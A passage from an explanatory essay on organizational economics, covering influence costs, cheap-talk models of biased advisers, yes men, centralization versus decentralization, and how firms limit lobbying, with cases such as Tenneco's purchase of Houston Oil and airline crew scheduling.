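The last two rows also show that a company can do worse by copying a more successful one. The company with the closed door has a loss of 6.20 and the one with the open door has a loss of 2.51, but opening the first company's door would raise its loss to 7.10. Its managers disagree more, which causes both its poor results and its rigid rule. Powell suggests that this could partly explain why the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found worse performance at firms with practices they scored as bad. His explanation assumes that firms choose their practices well. He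 allows that some may keep bad ones through ignorance or mistake, and those firms would gain from changing them.

### Lobbying between separate companies

The formula uses only N, the number of decisions the other side controls, so it applies whether or not Lena and Rob have the same employer. Powell therefore treats the arrangement as a single firm when one manager controls both decisions, and as two firms that trade with each other when control is divided.

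Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, counted influence as a cost of firms and bargaining as the cost of markets. Powell's main correction is that influence is a cost of markets too, because companies constantly lobby one another. A customer may press a supplier for a convenient delivery slot, for first pick of the best batches, or for particular people to work on its order. Powell therefore traces the costs of both markets and firms to influence.

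The correction matters most when a company considers selling a quarrelsome division. An earlier model by Margaret Meyer with Milgrom and Roberts treated such a sale as a decision rule that ignores what the division knows. Powell calls that rule a closed door, and choosing it is separate from choosing to sell. A division that still supplies its former parent after the sale will keep lobbying it, and the parent will now have to lobby the division in return. In the better-survey example, the cost of lobbying falls by about two fifths. It would disappear only if the two companies could easily find other partners, because neither would then care much what the other decided. Specialized assets, which make bargaining costly in Milgrom and Roberts's account, therefore also make lobbying between firms worthwhile.

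Airlines show why a company may still prefer to buy from a partner rather than merge with it. Large American carriers buy many of their short flights from regional airlines, whose staff earn less. Powell cites work by Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman, who argue that the main obstacle to a merger is that the regional staff would then lobby for the larger airline's pay. Tenneco had a similar problem when it bought another company, except that the company it bought had the better bonuses.

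Broader evidence on when firms merge only partly agrees with the model, and Powell offers an explanation. Studies have mostly found that firms bring a supplier in-house when the two depend heavily on each other, as he would predict, but they have found much less support for the idea that uncertainty has the same effect. In the model, uncertainty encourages more lobbying, which is a reason to put one person in charge and close them off from lobbying. But it also increases the harm from closing them off, because the loss from deciding without information rises with V. Disagreement does not have this second effect. Researchers could not measure the losses from rigid rules, so the two effects of uncertainty may have partly canceled out in their results. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring those losses.

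### What the model leaves out

Powell does not analyze a chief executive who favors neither division, like the one at the pump and valve company, but the formula gives a rough idea of that case. If her ideal lies halfway between those of two equally concerned division heads, each disagrees with her by only 0.5, but each has two decisions to lobby over. With α = 1 and φ = 0.5, each makes an effort of 0.5, in opposite directions, and the total loss from lobbying is 0.25, the same as under divided control. A head office that knows less than the divisions do would have to rely more on evidence they can skew, which means a higher φ and more lobbying. Powell expects that an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters would make good decisions but face a lot of influence activity.

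He also assumes that lobbying produces nothing useful. Rob puts his effort into wording the questions and never into asking more customers. In practice, someone who wants to be persuasive often has to learn the subject first. In *Information Transmission Through Influence Activities*, Choe and Park study division managers who already know the state of their own divisions and manipulate what headquarters hears about it. They give conditions under which this leaves headquarters better informed. Powell points out that if lobbying and learning go together, a boss who expects a lot of lobbying will trust the evidence more, which gives people a reason to lobby a lot, while a boss who expects little will trust it less and get little. Two identical companies could therefore end up with different amounts of lobbying.

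The strongest assumption is that Lena can subtract the tilt exactly. She can because she knows Rob's α, his ideal and his cost of effort, and because he chose the tilt before he knew anything about s that she didn't. Powell also worked out a version in which each manager first privately learns part of the truth. In one outcome of that version, the decision maker can still undo the tilt, but there may be others in which she cannot. In 1988, Milgrom and Roberts described cases so complex that nobody can unscramble the information, and decision makers must rely on facts they know to be incomplete or inaccurate. Powell sets those cases aside, so his figures include the managers' lost working time but not any harm that lobbying does to the decisions.

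## How stakes distort the information that reaches the top

Slanted reports lead to worse decisions only if the person in charge can't correct for them. Lena could correct for Rob's slant, so it took up his working time but did no other harm. In their chapter in the book edited by Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts accept that a decision maker can sometimes undo a distortion by allowing for people's motives.

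A decision maker can correct an inflated request only by knowing how much to take off, and Congress doesn't know this about the military's requests. Suppose the Air Force asks for 120 aircraft. The officers behind the request may believe the country needs 100 and have added 20 to keep ahead of the Navy, or they may believe it needs 120. Congress sees the same number in both cases. Even if Congress could work out the officers' motives, it would still have to infer what they know, which Milgrom and Roberts consider impossible. They therefore expect Congress to make some bad decisions.

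### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that information can also be lost when the motives are perfectly clear and the fact at issue is a single number. In their model, an informed sender sends messages to a receiver, who makes the decision. Economists call these messages cheap talk, because lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can check them.

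For the pump division on its own, the best investment is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to $10 million, and only the pump head knows which. The chief executive wants to invest exactly that amount, but the pump head always wants $1 million more. In units of $10 million, the best investment is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the pump head's bias, b, is 0.1. The executive and the pump head each lose the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one he or she wants.

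The pump head can't credibly report an exact figure. If Lena believed him, he would add $1 million, and if she subtracted $1 million to correct for that, he would add $2 million. She could correct for Rob's bias because slanting the survey took work, and he stopped when slanting it further wasn't worth the effort. The pump head can exaggerate without any effort, so he has no such stopping point.

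Suppose she asks only whether the right amount is above or below $5 million. If she believed the answer, she would invest $2.5 million after "low" and $7.5 million after "high". A pump head whose right figure is $4.5 million wants $5.5 million, which is closer to $7.5 million, so he answers "high", as does everyone with a figure above $4 million. Once she realizes this, she invests $2 million after "low" and $7 million after "high", and the dividing line moves down to $3.5 million. The line eventually settles at $3 million, where she invests $1.5 million after "low" and $6.5 million after "high". A pump head whose right figure is exactly $3 million wants $4 million, which is equally far from both, while those with lower figures prefer to answer "low" and the rest prefer "high".

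So two messages survive, split at 0.3. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, derives the general rule. If aₙ is the n-th dividing line, then

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1 the two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. A third range would not fit, because even if the lowest had no length at all, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the limits for this case: three messages require a bias below 1/12, and two require a bias below 1/4. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the pump head would answer "high" whatever he knew, so the chief executive ignores him.

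*Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji 1992), a software tool for solving such games, computes the losses by adding up the squared errors over the ranges. A range of length L contributes L³/12, so at a bias of 0.1 the expected squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. It would be 1/12, or about 0.083, if he said nothing, and 0 if he had no bias. The chief executive typically misses by about $1.8 million, compared with $2.9 million if she had to guess. Halving the bias to 0.05 allows three messages and reduces the squared error to about 0.016.

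The pump head suffers from this too. His expected loss is 0.041, which is her 0.031 plus the square of his bias. If she could trust him to report exactly, he would lose only 0.01. He would gladly commit to honesty before he learns the figure, but once he knows it he would want to exaggerate it. She would do better to let him choose the investment himself, because she would then lose only 0.01 from his bias.

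Some of this depends on the figure being able to take any value. Suppose the division can use only whole production lines at $2.5 million each, so the right investment is always a multiple of $2.5 million. The pump head still wants $1 million more than the right figure. If he tells the truth, he gets $1 million less than he wants, but if he claims an extra line, he gets $1.5 million too much. He therefore tells the truth, because he can't exaggerate by a smaller amount. Wolitzky notes that this no longer holds if the possible values are close enough together.

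The result of 0.031 also assumes that the two of them make the best possible use of a single message. They can always do worse, because if she expects his answers to be uninformative, she ignores them, and he then has no reason to make them informative.

A decision maker and a biased expert can sometimes do better with a less direct conversation. Krishna and Morgan's (2018) dictionary entry, *Cheap Talk*, lists longer exchanges, additional experts and contracts as ways to get more out of the expert. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a small chance of garbled messages can benefit both sides at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or never left, so the sender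 gives away less by staying silent and is therefore willing to use the pigeon.

People in laboratory experiments are more honest than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on those messages more than predicted. Average payoffs were still very close to those predicted. The theory therefore probably overstates how calculating people are but predicts the size of the loss fairly accurately.

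### Telling the boss what she already thinks

The head of the pump division slants his report because he wants money for pumps. But an employee may distort a report even when he doesn't care about the decision. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this behavior to subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor rates an employee by her own judgment because she has no objective measure of his work.

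In a hypothetical case, a chief executive has a rough private estimate that her company will sell 140,000 pumps next year, and she asks an analyst to make his own. She can't observe how hard he works, so she pays him more the closer his estimate is to hers. Both are estimates of the same thing, so a careful analyst will usually come closer to her figure than a careless one. The analyst's research points to 100,000, but he then hears from a colleague that she expects 140,000.

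If her estimate of 140,000 and his of 100,000 are equally reliable, the best forecast is their average, 120,000, which she could work out if he reported his own number. But he is paid for agreeing with her, so he reports 140,000. If she doesn't know that he heard her view, she will plan for 140,000 with more confidence, because she believes two people reached it independently. If she suspects that he did, she learns nothing from the research she paid for.

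The pay that motivates the analyst to work also makes him conform. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. He also finds that the problem is likely to make decision-making more centralized.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. In principle, then, firms don't have to choose between the two. This is less reassuring for firms that rely on a supervisor's opinion because they can't write precise contracts about the work, and those firms are the most likely to have yes men.

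Advisers also guess at the boss's opinion when they need her approval. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an adviser who agrees with his boss about which project is best but ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all. Suppose he can recommend an ordinary plant extension or an unusual new product, and he knows the new product is better this year. She might turn it down, because such products usually look worse to her than doing nothing. So he recommends the extension and she accepts it, though both would have chosen the new product if she had known what he knew.

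### Reporting up or talking across

A chief executive who hears only slanted reports could let the divisions decide for themselves. The usual objection is that divisions must coordinate, which seems to require someone at the top. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek tested this reasoning in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), using a cheap-talk model with two divisions.

Say that pumps and valves connect to the same pipes, and each division has to choose a fitting size. The best size for pump customers is θ₁ and for valve customers θ₂. Each head knows only his own customers' best size. If the divisions choose d₁ and d₂, the pump division's profit, apart from a constant, is

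−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the loss from a size that doesn't suit its customers, and the second is the loss from pumps and valves that don't match. The number δ measures how much coordination matters. The valve division's profit has the same form. Each division head puts weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, where λ lies between 0.5 and 1. Headquarters weights the two profits equally but doesn't know θ₁ or θ₂.

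Under centralization, both division heads report to headquarters, which sets both sizes. Suppose pump customers want a size somewhat larger than usual. The pump head expects headquarters to compromise between the divisions, so he claims his customers want a much larger one. The more coordination matters, the more headquarters compromises and the more he exaggerates, so headquarters learns less from his report.

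Under decentralization, the heads talk to each other and then each sets the size of his own part. The pump head still exaggerates, because he wants the valve head to choose a size closer to the pump's. But when mismatched parts are very costly, the valve head already wants to do so and listens closely to the pump head's plans, so the pump head has less to gain by exaggerating. The two heads therefore communicate better as coordination becomes more important.

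The table shows three cases calculated from the formulas of Alonso and colleagues. The first two rows give the share of uncertainty about a division's customers that remains after its head reports. The last two give the expected loss beyond what a fully informed headquarters would bear, with total uncertainty set at 100.

| | λ = 0.75, δ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75, δ = 4 | λ = 0.6, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
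| Uncertainty left after reporting up | 3.6% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Uncertainty left after talking across | 15.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Extra loss if headquarters decides | 2.68 | **4.76** | 2.49 |
| Extra loss if the divisions decide | **2.26** | 5.26 | **2.46** |

Headquarters always learns more from the division heads than they learn from each other, since its aims are closer to each head's than the heads' aims are to one another. But it can still make worse decisions, because it relies on reports about both markets, while each head knows his own market directly. In the first column, coordination matters little, so this direct knowledge lets the heads decide better than headquarters. In the second, coordination matters a great deal, and each head counts his own profit three times as heavily as the other's. The heads then adapt too much to their own customers, and headquarters decides better.

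In the third column, coordination matters just as much, but the heads are less partisan, and decentralization does better. Alonso and colleagues prove that this holds for any positive δ if λ is above 0.5 and below 17/28 (about 0.61). At the upper limit, a head counts his own division's profit about one and a half times as heavily as the other's. With more partisan heads, decentralization does better only when coordination matters little enough. Its advantage in the third column is tiny, though, and a company in that position would lose almost nothing by centralizing, so the model is a better argument against centralizing automatically than for decentralizing.

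The result also depends on the two divisions being alike. If one sets its size first, or depends far more on coordination than the other, headquarters does better whenever coordination is important enough, even if the division heads are only slightly partisan. For any given need for coordination, though, decentralization still does better if the heads are close enough to impartial. In the model, centralization can do worse only because headquarters can't commit to a rule for using the reports.

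General Motors fits the pattern. Before 1918, its division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the corporation performed. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, left the managers in charge of their divisions but set up committees for exchanging information across divisions, including one for engineers in 1923. The company also adopted a bonus plan that took the whole corporation's profit into account. Sloan later wrote that the plan did almost as much as the system of coordination to make decentralization work. This is one executive's account of his own company, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested their predictions.

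### When influence informs

People who want something have a reason to prove that they should get it. The claims discussed so far could not be proved, but a division head can often show a signed order or a laboratory test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of communication into cheap talk, in which people can say anything, and verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold evidence but cannot lie.

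That difference can restore all the lost information. Suppose an outside laboratory has graded the new pump from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely. The pump head can show the chief executive the certificate or keep quiet, and he wants her to think as well of the pump as possible. If she took silence to mean an average pump, at 5.5, he would show any grade of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so he would also show a 4 or a 5. By the same reasoning, he would show a 3, and then a 2. He would withhold only a grade of 1, which she could infer from his silence.

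This works only if she knows that the certificate exists. If half of all new pumps never go to the laboratory, a division may be silent because it has no grade to report. A division head whose pump received a grade of 4 or less then does best to say nothing, and she will rate a silent division's pump at about 4.6. She also has to know in which direction he would like to mislead her. With Congress and the military, she would know neither of these things.

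A rival can make up for what the chief executive doesn't know. In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts analyzed decision makers who rely on interested parties, and their later chapter cites that work for the claim that efficient decisions can survive distortion. Suppose the valve head can also get the certificate, and gains whenever the chief executive thinks less of the pump. He will show her the certificate if she overrates the pump, and the pump head will show it to her if she underrates it. One of them will always correct her, so she doesn't need to understand their motives or notice a suspicious silence.

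For this to work, both sides must have access to the evidence, and their interests must be opposed on the question she has to decide. The Navy has a reason to expose padding in the Air Force's request if it might get the money instead. But neither service gains by showing that the whole military budget is too large. Likewise, the pump and valve heads may correct each other about how to divide $10 million, yet agree to keep quiet about whether the company should invest it at all.

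Rivalry is less reliable when advisers can't prove their claims. If two advisers know the same fact, the chief executive could threaten to do something they both hate whenever their reports differ. Wolitzky explains that both may then tell the truth, provided such an action exists and she would have a reason to take it. But an honest mistake by either adviser would also trigger the punishment. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, required that the advisers' behavior hold up when they observe the facts with some error. Under that requirement, some information stays hidden, and the chief executive does best to consult advisers with small, opposite biases. Even this would not help much in the case of the pipe fittings, because each head knows only about his own customers and can't contradict the other.

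Thordal-Le Quement found that having more experts available can also hurt a decision maker who consults them one after another, at a cost, without knowing which are biased. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones so that the decision maker stops asking.

An adviser with no rival and no proof can still be useful if he has options to compare. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are all uniform between 0 and 1. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer would ignore any claim that both goods are excellent. But he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he tells her, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. A division head who would be happy with funding for either of his projects is in the same position, as long as the two look equally promising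 to his boss. If one looks better to her in advance, he may pander in the way Che and colleagues describe.

All of these people already know the facts, but often somebody has to find them out first, and then a stake in the decision can be valuable. Suppose a pump project is equally likely to be good, earning the company 10, or bad, losing it 14. On average it loses 2, so the chief executive rejects it unless she sees proof. Funding is worth 4 to the pump head. He can run a trial that takes up work worth 1, which he pays for through a lower bonus. If the project is good, the trial gives him proof that he can show her and could not have faked.

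The manager expects to gain 1 from the trial (half of 4, minus 1), so he runs it. The company funds the project only if it is good, and earns 5 on average, minus the work worth 1. If he had no stake in the decision, he would not run the trial, and the company would reject all such projects, including the good half. A company that removes its managers' stakes to prevent lobbying may therefore also discourage them from finding out which projects are good.

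Which manager investigates a project depends on what the chief executive would do without evidence. If a bad project loses only 6, the average project earns 2, so she approves it unless somebody objects. The pump head now has no reason to run a trial, but the valve head does if he would get the money instead and a trial can prove that the project is bad. If his stake and the cost of the trial are the same as they were for the pump head, he runs it, and the company again earns 5 on average before the cost of the trial.

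The decision-maker can also refuse to listen to any manager who hasn't done the research. This threat is more credible than a threat to ignore lobbying in general, because if both sides expect an unprepared manager's claims to be uninformative, they will be. But she has to be able to see whether a manager has done the research.

Research of this kind helps only if evidence is hard to fake. If faking a result were easier for the pump head than running a real trial, his stake would lead him to fake it. His stake also doesn't guarantee that the research is worth the work. Suppose a good project earns the company only 1 and a bad one loses 2, while funding is still worth 4 to him and a trial still takes work worth 1. He runs the trial exactly as before, and the company spends 1 to gain an average of 0.5.

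## How organizations limit influence, and what the limits cost

How much people gain by lobbying depends on how their company gathers information, makes decisions and pays them, all of which it can change. In 1988 Milgrom and Roberts compared three such changes: limiting access to decision makers, changing the decision criteria to favor people who do their present work well, and paying people directly for putting their time into that work. They showed that an efficiently designed organization always uses the first two before it uses money. In a later chapter for a book edited by Alt and Shepsle, they also discussed narrower pay differences, separate budgets and the sale of whole divisions.

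### Limiting access

A closed-door policy blocks information that people could slant, along with any truth in it. Many companies use a narrower rule that lets employees talk to their own manager but not to anyone above him. A common explanation is that top managers would otherwise receive too many messages. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) argues that the rule also protects the quality of hiring.

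Suppose the head of the pump division is weak at his job and has to hire a deputy. A talented deputy would improve the division's results, but might also convince the chief executive that the deputy should run it. The division head may therefore deliberately hire someone weaker, which Friebel and Raith call strategic recruiting, or neglect to train the deputy he has.

In one model, top management promotes a deputy if it learns that the deputy is better than the manager. Otherwise it keeps the manager if his unit did well and dismisses him if it did badly. Suppose a weak manager's unit succeeds 60 percent of the time with a good deputy and 30 percent with a poor one. If deputies can't communicate with top management, the manager prefers a good deputy because he is twice as likely to keep his job with one. If a good deputy's message reaches top management with probability p, the manager's chance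 of keeping his job falls to 0.6 × (1 − p). When p is above one half, that chance is below 30 percent, so he prefers a poor deputy.

He won't go to either extreme, because finding good people takes effort and head office may object to a bad candidate. If we weight these two drawbacks to keep the arithmetic simple, the chance that he ends up with a good deputy is also 0.6 × (1 − p).

| Chance that a good deputy's message gets through | Chance that a weak manager has a good deputy | Chance that the deputy replaces him |
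|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, complete openness uncovers no talent because weak managers stop hiring talented people. With other numbers, complete openness can be the best policy, and Friebel and Raith also find cases where partial access or no access is best.

The ban's main drawback is that some weak managers stay in jobs their deputies would do better. It also leaves the pump head as the only person who reports on pumps, so nobody else in his division can tell the chief executive that he used his most optimistic salesman's forecast. A company could instead calm its managers' fears by guaranteeing their jobs, as universities do for professors, or by promoting good deputies into other units. Friebel and Raith think a ban may be more efficient than these alternatives. They expect bans where top management can't easily monitor hiring,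 where hiring well takes managers a lot of effort, and where people earn most of their rewards late in a career with one employer.

As evidence, they cite a survey of 305 firms, only 9 percent of which had subordinates appraise their managers. They also quote management writers who warn that middle managers resent employees who bypass them. The low figure fits the theory, but some of the warnings are about managers who punish employees for rating them badly. A company could want to avoid that even if all its managers hired as well as they could.

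### Changing the criteria, and why money comes last

In the earlier promotion example, each candidate gained 12 by polishing his credentials and lost only 2 in bonus. The firm can change this incentive by promoting whoever has produced more. A candidate who polishes his credentials would then produce 20 less than a rival who doesn't, and would probably lose the promotion.

Promoting on past output leads to worse appointments, since the most productive engineer may be a poor manager. In the example, the firm loses the 10 it gained from choosing the better candidate, but it can avoid some of that loss. Suppose the difference between the candidates' value in the senior job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and past output doesn't predict who is better. If output decides only when the difference is below 20, it decides half of all promotions, but the firm loses an average of just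 2.5 per promotion because mistakes matter least in these cases.

The alternative is to raise the bonus for output until polishing costs a candidate more than the 12 he gains, which would take a bonus six times as large. Output depends partly on luck, so a larger bonus also exposes him to more risk. *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) notes that pay that gives an employee effective incentives often makes him bear risk he doesn't want. The extra pay needed to make up for a risk grows roughly with the square of its size, so a sixfold bonus would make this extra pay about 36 times as high.

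This suggests why a firm should try changing its promotion criterion before it offers bonuses. The firm was going to promote somebody anyway, and a new criterion can make that promotion a reward for work. A bonus leaves the reward for polishing unchanged, so it has to be large enough to outweigh that reward. The firm may still need the bonus if it has no promotion to give or can't commit to the new criterion.

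Promotion by seniority limits influence activities more than promotion by output does, because employees cannot change when they were hired. But it gives them no reason to work harder, and it ignores both talent and fit.

Companies can also change the criteria for investments. Milgrom and Roberts cite work by Bengt Holmstrom and Joan Ricart on companies whose managers are afraid of risky projects. These companies counter the fear by rewarding managers for investment and growth themselves, then restrain them with a high hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must promise. If money costs the company 10 percent and the hurdle rate is 15 percent, it will reject a project that would have earned 12 percent. Managers may also pursue the wrong projects because they get credit for size.

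### Narrowing pay differences

A firm can also make promotion less valuable to the candidates. Polishing raises a candidate's chance of promotion by 40 percentage points and costs him 2, so he stops once the promotion is worth less than 5 to him. In the example it is worth 30, so the firm would have to remove more than five sixths of the difference between the two jobs, counting status and interesting work as well as pay.

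Milgrom argued in 1986 that employers pay higher wages in jobs where they have the most to lose if the employee leaves. A firm that evens out its pay to limit influence will therefore have trouble keeping the people it most needs. Milgrom and Roberts list this among the drawbacks of such remedies, since too many valued employees quit for higher pay.

Milgrom and Roberts interpret the employment practices of Japanese firms in the 1980s as a combination of these remedies. The firms employed key decision makers for life and promoted people largely by seniority. They paid people of the same age similar amounts, and their senior executives earned relatively little. These practices left employees with less to gain from any particular decision, so the firms could consult them widely without much harm and had less need to restrict their access to decision makers.

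Lifetime employment probably weakens some reasons to lobby and strengthens others. It protects an employee from losing his job over an investment decision, which gives him less reason to lobby about it. But an employee who expects never to leave has to live with every posting and boss he gets, and on Milgrom's account of employment contracts that gives him more to lobby about. Firms may have needed the even pay and the seniority rule partly for this reason. The practices may also have had purposes unrelated to influence, such as encouraging firms to train people who would stay.

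### Decisions that matter mostly to employees

A company can't write a rule for every decision. Milgrom (1988) argues that an efficient organization limits managers' discretion especially over decisions that greatly affect how benefits are divided among employees but otherwise matter little to the organization. When managers have discretion over such decisions, employees lobby them heavily, and the decisions improve very little.

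Airlines make many decisions of this kind. A flight attendant cares a great deal about getting a good route and living near her base, but passengers get much the same service from any trained crew. If a manager assigned the routes and 200 attendants each spent an hour a month trying to win his favor, his judgment would have to bring enough benefit to make up for 200 hours of their time each month.

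At Trans World Airlines in the early 1980s, the union contract left little to managers' judgment in assigning flight attendants. In a 1989 case between the airline and the union, the U.S. Supreme Court described a complex bidding system that gave the most senior attendants the best chance at the assignments, schedules and bases they preferred. The Los Angeles and San Francisco bases were especially desirable. Senior attendants were also the least exposed to the periodic layoffs common in the industry.

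Some assignments do matter to the airline, because passengers on an international flight may need somebody who speaks their language. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York described United's contract in *Ass'n of Flight Attendants v. United Airlines* (1992). The airline could reserve two places on a wide-bodied aircraft, and one on a narrow-bodied aircraft, for attendants qualified in a foreign language, but it had to fill them by seniority among those who qualified. United thought the numbers were too low and tried to raise them in collective bargaining. The contract had removed some useful discretion and, as Milgrom's rule would predict, the airline wanted more control over the assignments that affected its passengers.

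A fixed rule also creates privileges, which people can sell. The Star Tribune, in *How to build a better scheduling system for flight crews* (2019), reported that American Airlines had begun investigating attendants who used their seniority to get popular routes and then sold them to junior colleagues for an average of $200. United found the same practice and threatened to fire people for it. The sales show how much a single assignment can be worth to an employee. Selling routes probably wastes less time than lobbying a scheduler would, but it encourages senior staff to bid for routes they never intend to fly.

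A boss can also hand the decision to the employee instead of fixing a rule. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from a different point than Milgrom but reach a similar conclusion. A boss should delegate decisions that the subordinate cares a lot about and she cares less about, because the subordinate will then take more initiative in finding out what to do, but she loses control over the result. Delegation also works poorly for scarce goods such as the San Francisco base, because too many attendants would choose it if they could.

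### Separate budgets

Some universities require each school to be a "tub on its own bottom", living on the revenue it raises itself, apart from formula-based payments to or from the central administration. Where the center sets and funds salaries, research support and teaching loads, professors have a reason to complain that another school gets better terms. Under separate budgets they still complain, as Milgrom and Roberts observe, but they gain less by it because the center can't easily move money between schools.

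The university can't easily move the money for good reasons either. An engineering school with twice as many applicants as places may have to turn students away while the law school renovates its library. The pump and valve company would face the same problem if each division could invest only its own profits. The chief executive would no longer have to choose between slanted forecasts, but an old division with steady profits and no ideas would have more to invest than a new one with a good product that hasn't sold yet.

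### Selling a division

People are likely to try hardest to influence decisions when they expect to lose their jobs. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) argues that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates influence costs in a company with several units. If orders for valves are falling, people in the valve division have good reason to ask for some of the pump division's profits to cover their losses and postpone the cuts. People in an independent valve company facing the same decline would have no pump profits to ask for.

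Meyer and colleagues use this to help explain why firms tend to sell poorly performing units, and why the buyers are often already in a related business. A company that makes only valves would have less unrelated profit for the new unit to claim. Such a buyer may also be able to use the factory better and offer a higher price, so the pattern of sales alone can't show that influence was the reason. The drawback of selling is that the parent no longer rescues a unit that deserves it. A valve division that needs $2 million to get through one bad year may close if nobody outside the company believes its forecast.

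Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), in *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts*, dispute that joining two firms always makes internal politics worse. They study an influence activity in which a manager makes her division less attractive to buyers so that the owners won't sell it. She might, for example, tie its machines to a system that no buyer uses. Suppose buyers would pay 110 for the division if she left it alone and 95 if she protected herself. Protecting herself prevents a sale only if the division is worth between 95 and 110 to its present owners. In the table, she loses more from a sale than from the effort of protecting herself.

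| Value if kept, before a merger | Gain or loss from merging | Value if kept, after it | Owners get without the merger | Owners get with the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +12 | 112 | 100 | 112 |
| 100 | −10 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 90 | +10 | 100 | 110 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the manager tries to protect herself only if the division stays independent. After the merger, nothing she does would change whether the owners keep or sell the division, so she doesn't try. In the second row, the merger would reduce the value of keeping the division by 10, but it leaves the owners 10 better off because it ensures they sell at the full price. In the third row, a merger with a real benefit of 10 makes the division just valuable enough for her efforts to save it, and the owners lose 10. Whether a boundary limits this kind of influence therefore depends on what the units are worth to each other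 and to outsiders.

### When an internal boundary fails

A company might try to get the benefits of a separate firm without selling off a division. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) compares the histories of IBM and Microsoft to find out why dominant firms often do badly when technology changes. In principle, a dominant firm could copy a new competitor by creating what the paper calls a "firm within a firm". IBM's personal computer division had considerable independence until headquarters took much of its power away in 1984.

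Bresnahan and colleagues found that the arrangement broke down as the new business grew. Both the old and new businesses needed certain assets that belonged to the whole company, and sharing them did serious harm to both and caused severe conflict. Eventually each company gave the old business control over the new one, which they say effectively crippled it. An internal boundary is hard to maintain when both sides need the same asset, because somebody has to decide how to use it, and both sides will lobby that person.

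IBM also had other difficulties with the personal computer. A published comment on *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* emphasizes how well IBM's strengths fit together: gradual improvement of its own designs, in-house production, proprietary standards, central coordination and a reputation for service after the sale. A company with those habits might have struggled in a market for cheap machines that ran other firms' software, even if its managers had never lobbied one another. The two explanations are compatible, since people who were good at the old business would have sincerely believed the new one should be run the same way.

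### What drove people out of Houston Oil

Milgrom and Roberts think a conglomerate's purchase of an unrelated company tests their theory especially well, because the buyer doesn't combine the two operations and the main change is that somebody new has the authority to intervene. Their main example was Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil, which lost about a third of its managers within a year.

They describe specific new opportunities for influence. The head of an older division can demand that the new one buy supplies from him. Suppose he charges $100 for a part that an outside supplier sells for $90. He can argue that one more part costs him only $70 to make, so the whole company would save $20 if the new division bought from him. He may be right, so the chief executive has to look into it. Meanwhile, the new division's head has to prepare arguments for keeping his staff's high bonuses and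 filling vacancies from within.

Bonuses were the source of discontent at Houston. Tenneco's insistence on one standard of pay for everyone was a way of narrowing pay differences, and the departures seem to have been a drawback of that remedy. On this reading, the employees who left weren't the ones lobbying, and no evidence shows how much other Tenneco employees lobbied.

The departures could also have had simpler causes. Oil prices were close to a peak in 1980 and 1981, so experienced explorationists probably had other offers. Some people leave after any takeover, and Milgrom and Roberts give no departure rates for other oil companies or other acquisitions in those years. Oil explorers can also start their own companies. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that about 25 former Tenneco employees were forming the first staff of a new exploration company, Newfield. They left because Tenneco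 had just sold its oil business, not because of a quarrel over bonuses.

The trouble at Houston seems to have come from the loss of its bonuses or from the takeover itself, rather than from oil people's dislike of working for a conglomerate. Hart Energy, a trade publisher, reported that some 700 former Tenneco Oil employees were to gather for a reunion 25 years after that sale. People who had hated the company would presumably have stayed away, but the number is large enough to suggest that many oil people didn't mind working for a conglomerate.

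The later sale also shows the risk of inferring influence costs from who buys what. In 1988 Tenneco sold its oil business in pieces for more than $7.3 billion. *Tenneco to Sell Oil Interests for $7.3 Billion*, in the Los Angeles Times, lists Chevron among the buyers and reports that it paid about $2.6 billion for the Gulf of Mexico holdings. A conglomerate was selling to firms in the same line of business, as Meyer and colleagues would expect. But the business had rich reserves, and an earlier article in the same newspaper, *Tenneco to Sell Huge Reserves of Oil and Gas*, reports that the sale was meant to reduce debt and, apparently, to avert a takeover.

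### Constitutions and the fight over rules

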